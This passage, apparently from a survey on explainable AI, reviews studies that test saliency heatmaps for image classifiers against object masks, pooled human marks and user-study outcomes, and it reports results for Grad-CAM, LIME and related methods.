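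Somani and Prasad recommend using heatmaps as hints. They combined several maps of the same image, giving more weight to maps that were concentrated and agreed with the others. They then gave SAM2 the highest-ranked points as object and the lowest-ranked as background. The resulting masks had an average IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, against 79.4% for a network trained on full human outlines. Much of this result is due to SAM2, which was trained on over a billion masks, and Somani and Prasad acknowledge that their success depended on its ability to correct the maps. The quality of the hints mattered too, since combining maps added at least five percentage points over the best single map.

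Somani and Prasad suggest that segmentation quality could also help diagnose explanations, but they concede that poor overlap has the same two possible causes as any low mask score.

### Does a high score mean a helpful heatmap?

A mask score could also be a cheap substitute for testing heatmaps on people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) checked this with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw a picture, the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, then decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training pictures with the same label.

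One group's heatmaps came from a program that highlights the most prominent object and takes no input from the classifier. Two-thirds of the pictures had a wrong label, including some that the researchers had altered to mislead the classifier. The table shows the average percentage of correct decisions.

| What participants saw besides the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
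| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap didn't differ significantly, so a map with no information about the classifier was about as helpful as Grad-CAM.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether participants did better on pictures whose heatmaps matched the human box. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with IoU and 0.21 with the pointing game, so each score explained about 5% of the variation. All correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for extremal perturbations on both datasets.

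These correlations probably understate the connection. Some pictures had only two participants per heatmap, and such noisy measurements weaken correlations. The analysis also used only pictures with correct labels, so the right answer was always "yes". It tests whether a well-placed heatmap makes people more likely to accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them catch a mistake.

A later study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger connection, though not one that would help in choosing a method. In it, 166 graduates in information technology each saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they viewed three pictures with heatmaps and estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly.

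| Method | Mass accuracy | Average error of the estimates, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 18.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.44 | 20.3 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 21.3 |

Grad-CAM had the lowest mask score but led to the best estimates. Part of its advantage may be that participants saw its colours on top of the photograph, but saw guided backpropagation's maps without the photograph.

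Within a single method, the relation was reversed. A 0.1 increase in mass accuracy was associated with a decrease in error of 1.4 points for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points for guided backpropagation, while the effect for LIME was not significant. Kares and colleagues conclude that mass accuracy was the score most closely associated with users' estimates. But mass accuracy varied over only 12 classes, and the statistical model accounted for differences between participants but not between classes. Classes with large, clear objects may be easier to judge regardless of the heatmap's quality.

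### Marks from ten people

An object outline gives a dog's tail as much weight as its face, although people rarely consider them equally important. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, therefore asked ten people per image to mark the areas that best represented the object, and pooled the marks into a graded mask. For animals, the face often had the most weight.

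The researchers compared both kinds of mask with people's opinions by asking another 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps of 100 cat and dog pictures from 1 to 10. They scored each map as 1 minus its average per-pixel difference from the mask. The scores correlated with the ratings at 0.43 for the pooled mask and 0.27 for the object outline. The pooled mask is therefore the better reference for what people consider a good explanation, although scores based on it explain only about 18% of the variation in ratings.

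Mohseni and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't measure fidelity to the classifier. They also removed marks outside the object's outline, so a map that correctly revealed a background shortcut would lose points.

People rated maps that missed part of the object more harshly than maps that highlighted the background. This bias matters for audits because highlighted background is what should alert an engineer to a shortcut. High ratings also don't guarantee usefulness. In the study by Kares and colleagues, participants were about equally satisfied with all three methods, even though Grad-CAM led to better estimates.

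### Which question does the map answer?

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that the right map depends on what the user wants to know. A user who asks "Why husky?" wants the evidence for one class, while a user who asks "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" wants only the features that separate the two breeds. If the user asks "Why dog?", the question covers a group of classes, so features that all dogs share become important.

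Suppose general dog features add 3 points to both the husky score and the shih-tzu score, and blue eyes add 2 points to the husky score only. A map for "Why husky?" should put 60% of its attribution on the general features and 40% on the eyes. A map for "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" should put all of it on the eyes, because the points from the general features cancel out. Both maps have a mass accuracy of 1 against an outline of the dog, so we can't use the outline to tell which question a map answers. The first map scores 0.4 against a mask of the eyes alone, and the second scores 1.

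Elisha and colleagues black out the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 10% instead of proposing new masks, and they measure a different change for each question. For "Why dog?", they measure how far the probabilities of all the dog breeds fall on average. For a comparison between two classes, they track the gap between the two probabilities.

They tested ten explanation methods, adapting them to the different questions where necessary. The methods ranked in almost the same order for every question. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which several of the same researchers had developed, always came first, and Integrated Gradients always came last on convolutional networks. The results give little reason to choose a different method for each question, as long as the method can be adapted to produce the map the user asked for.
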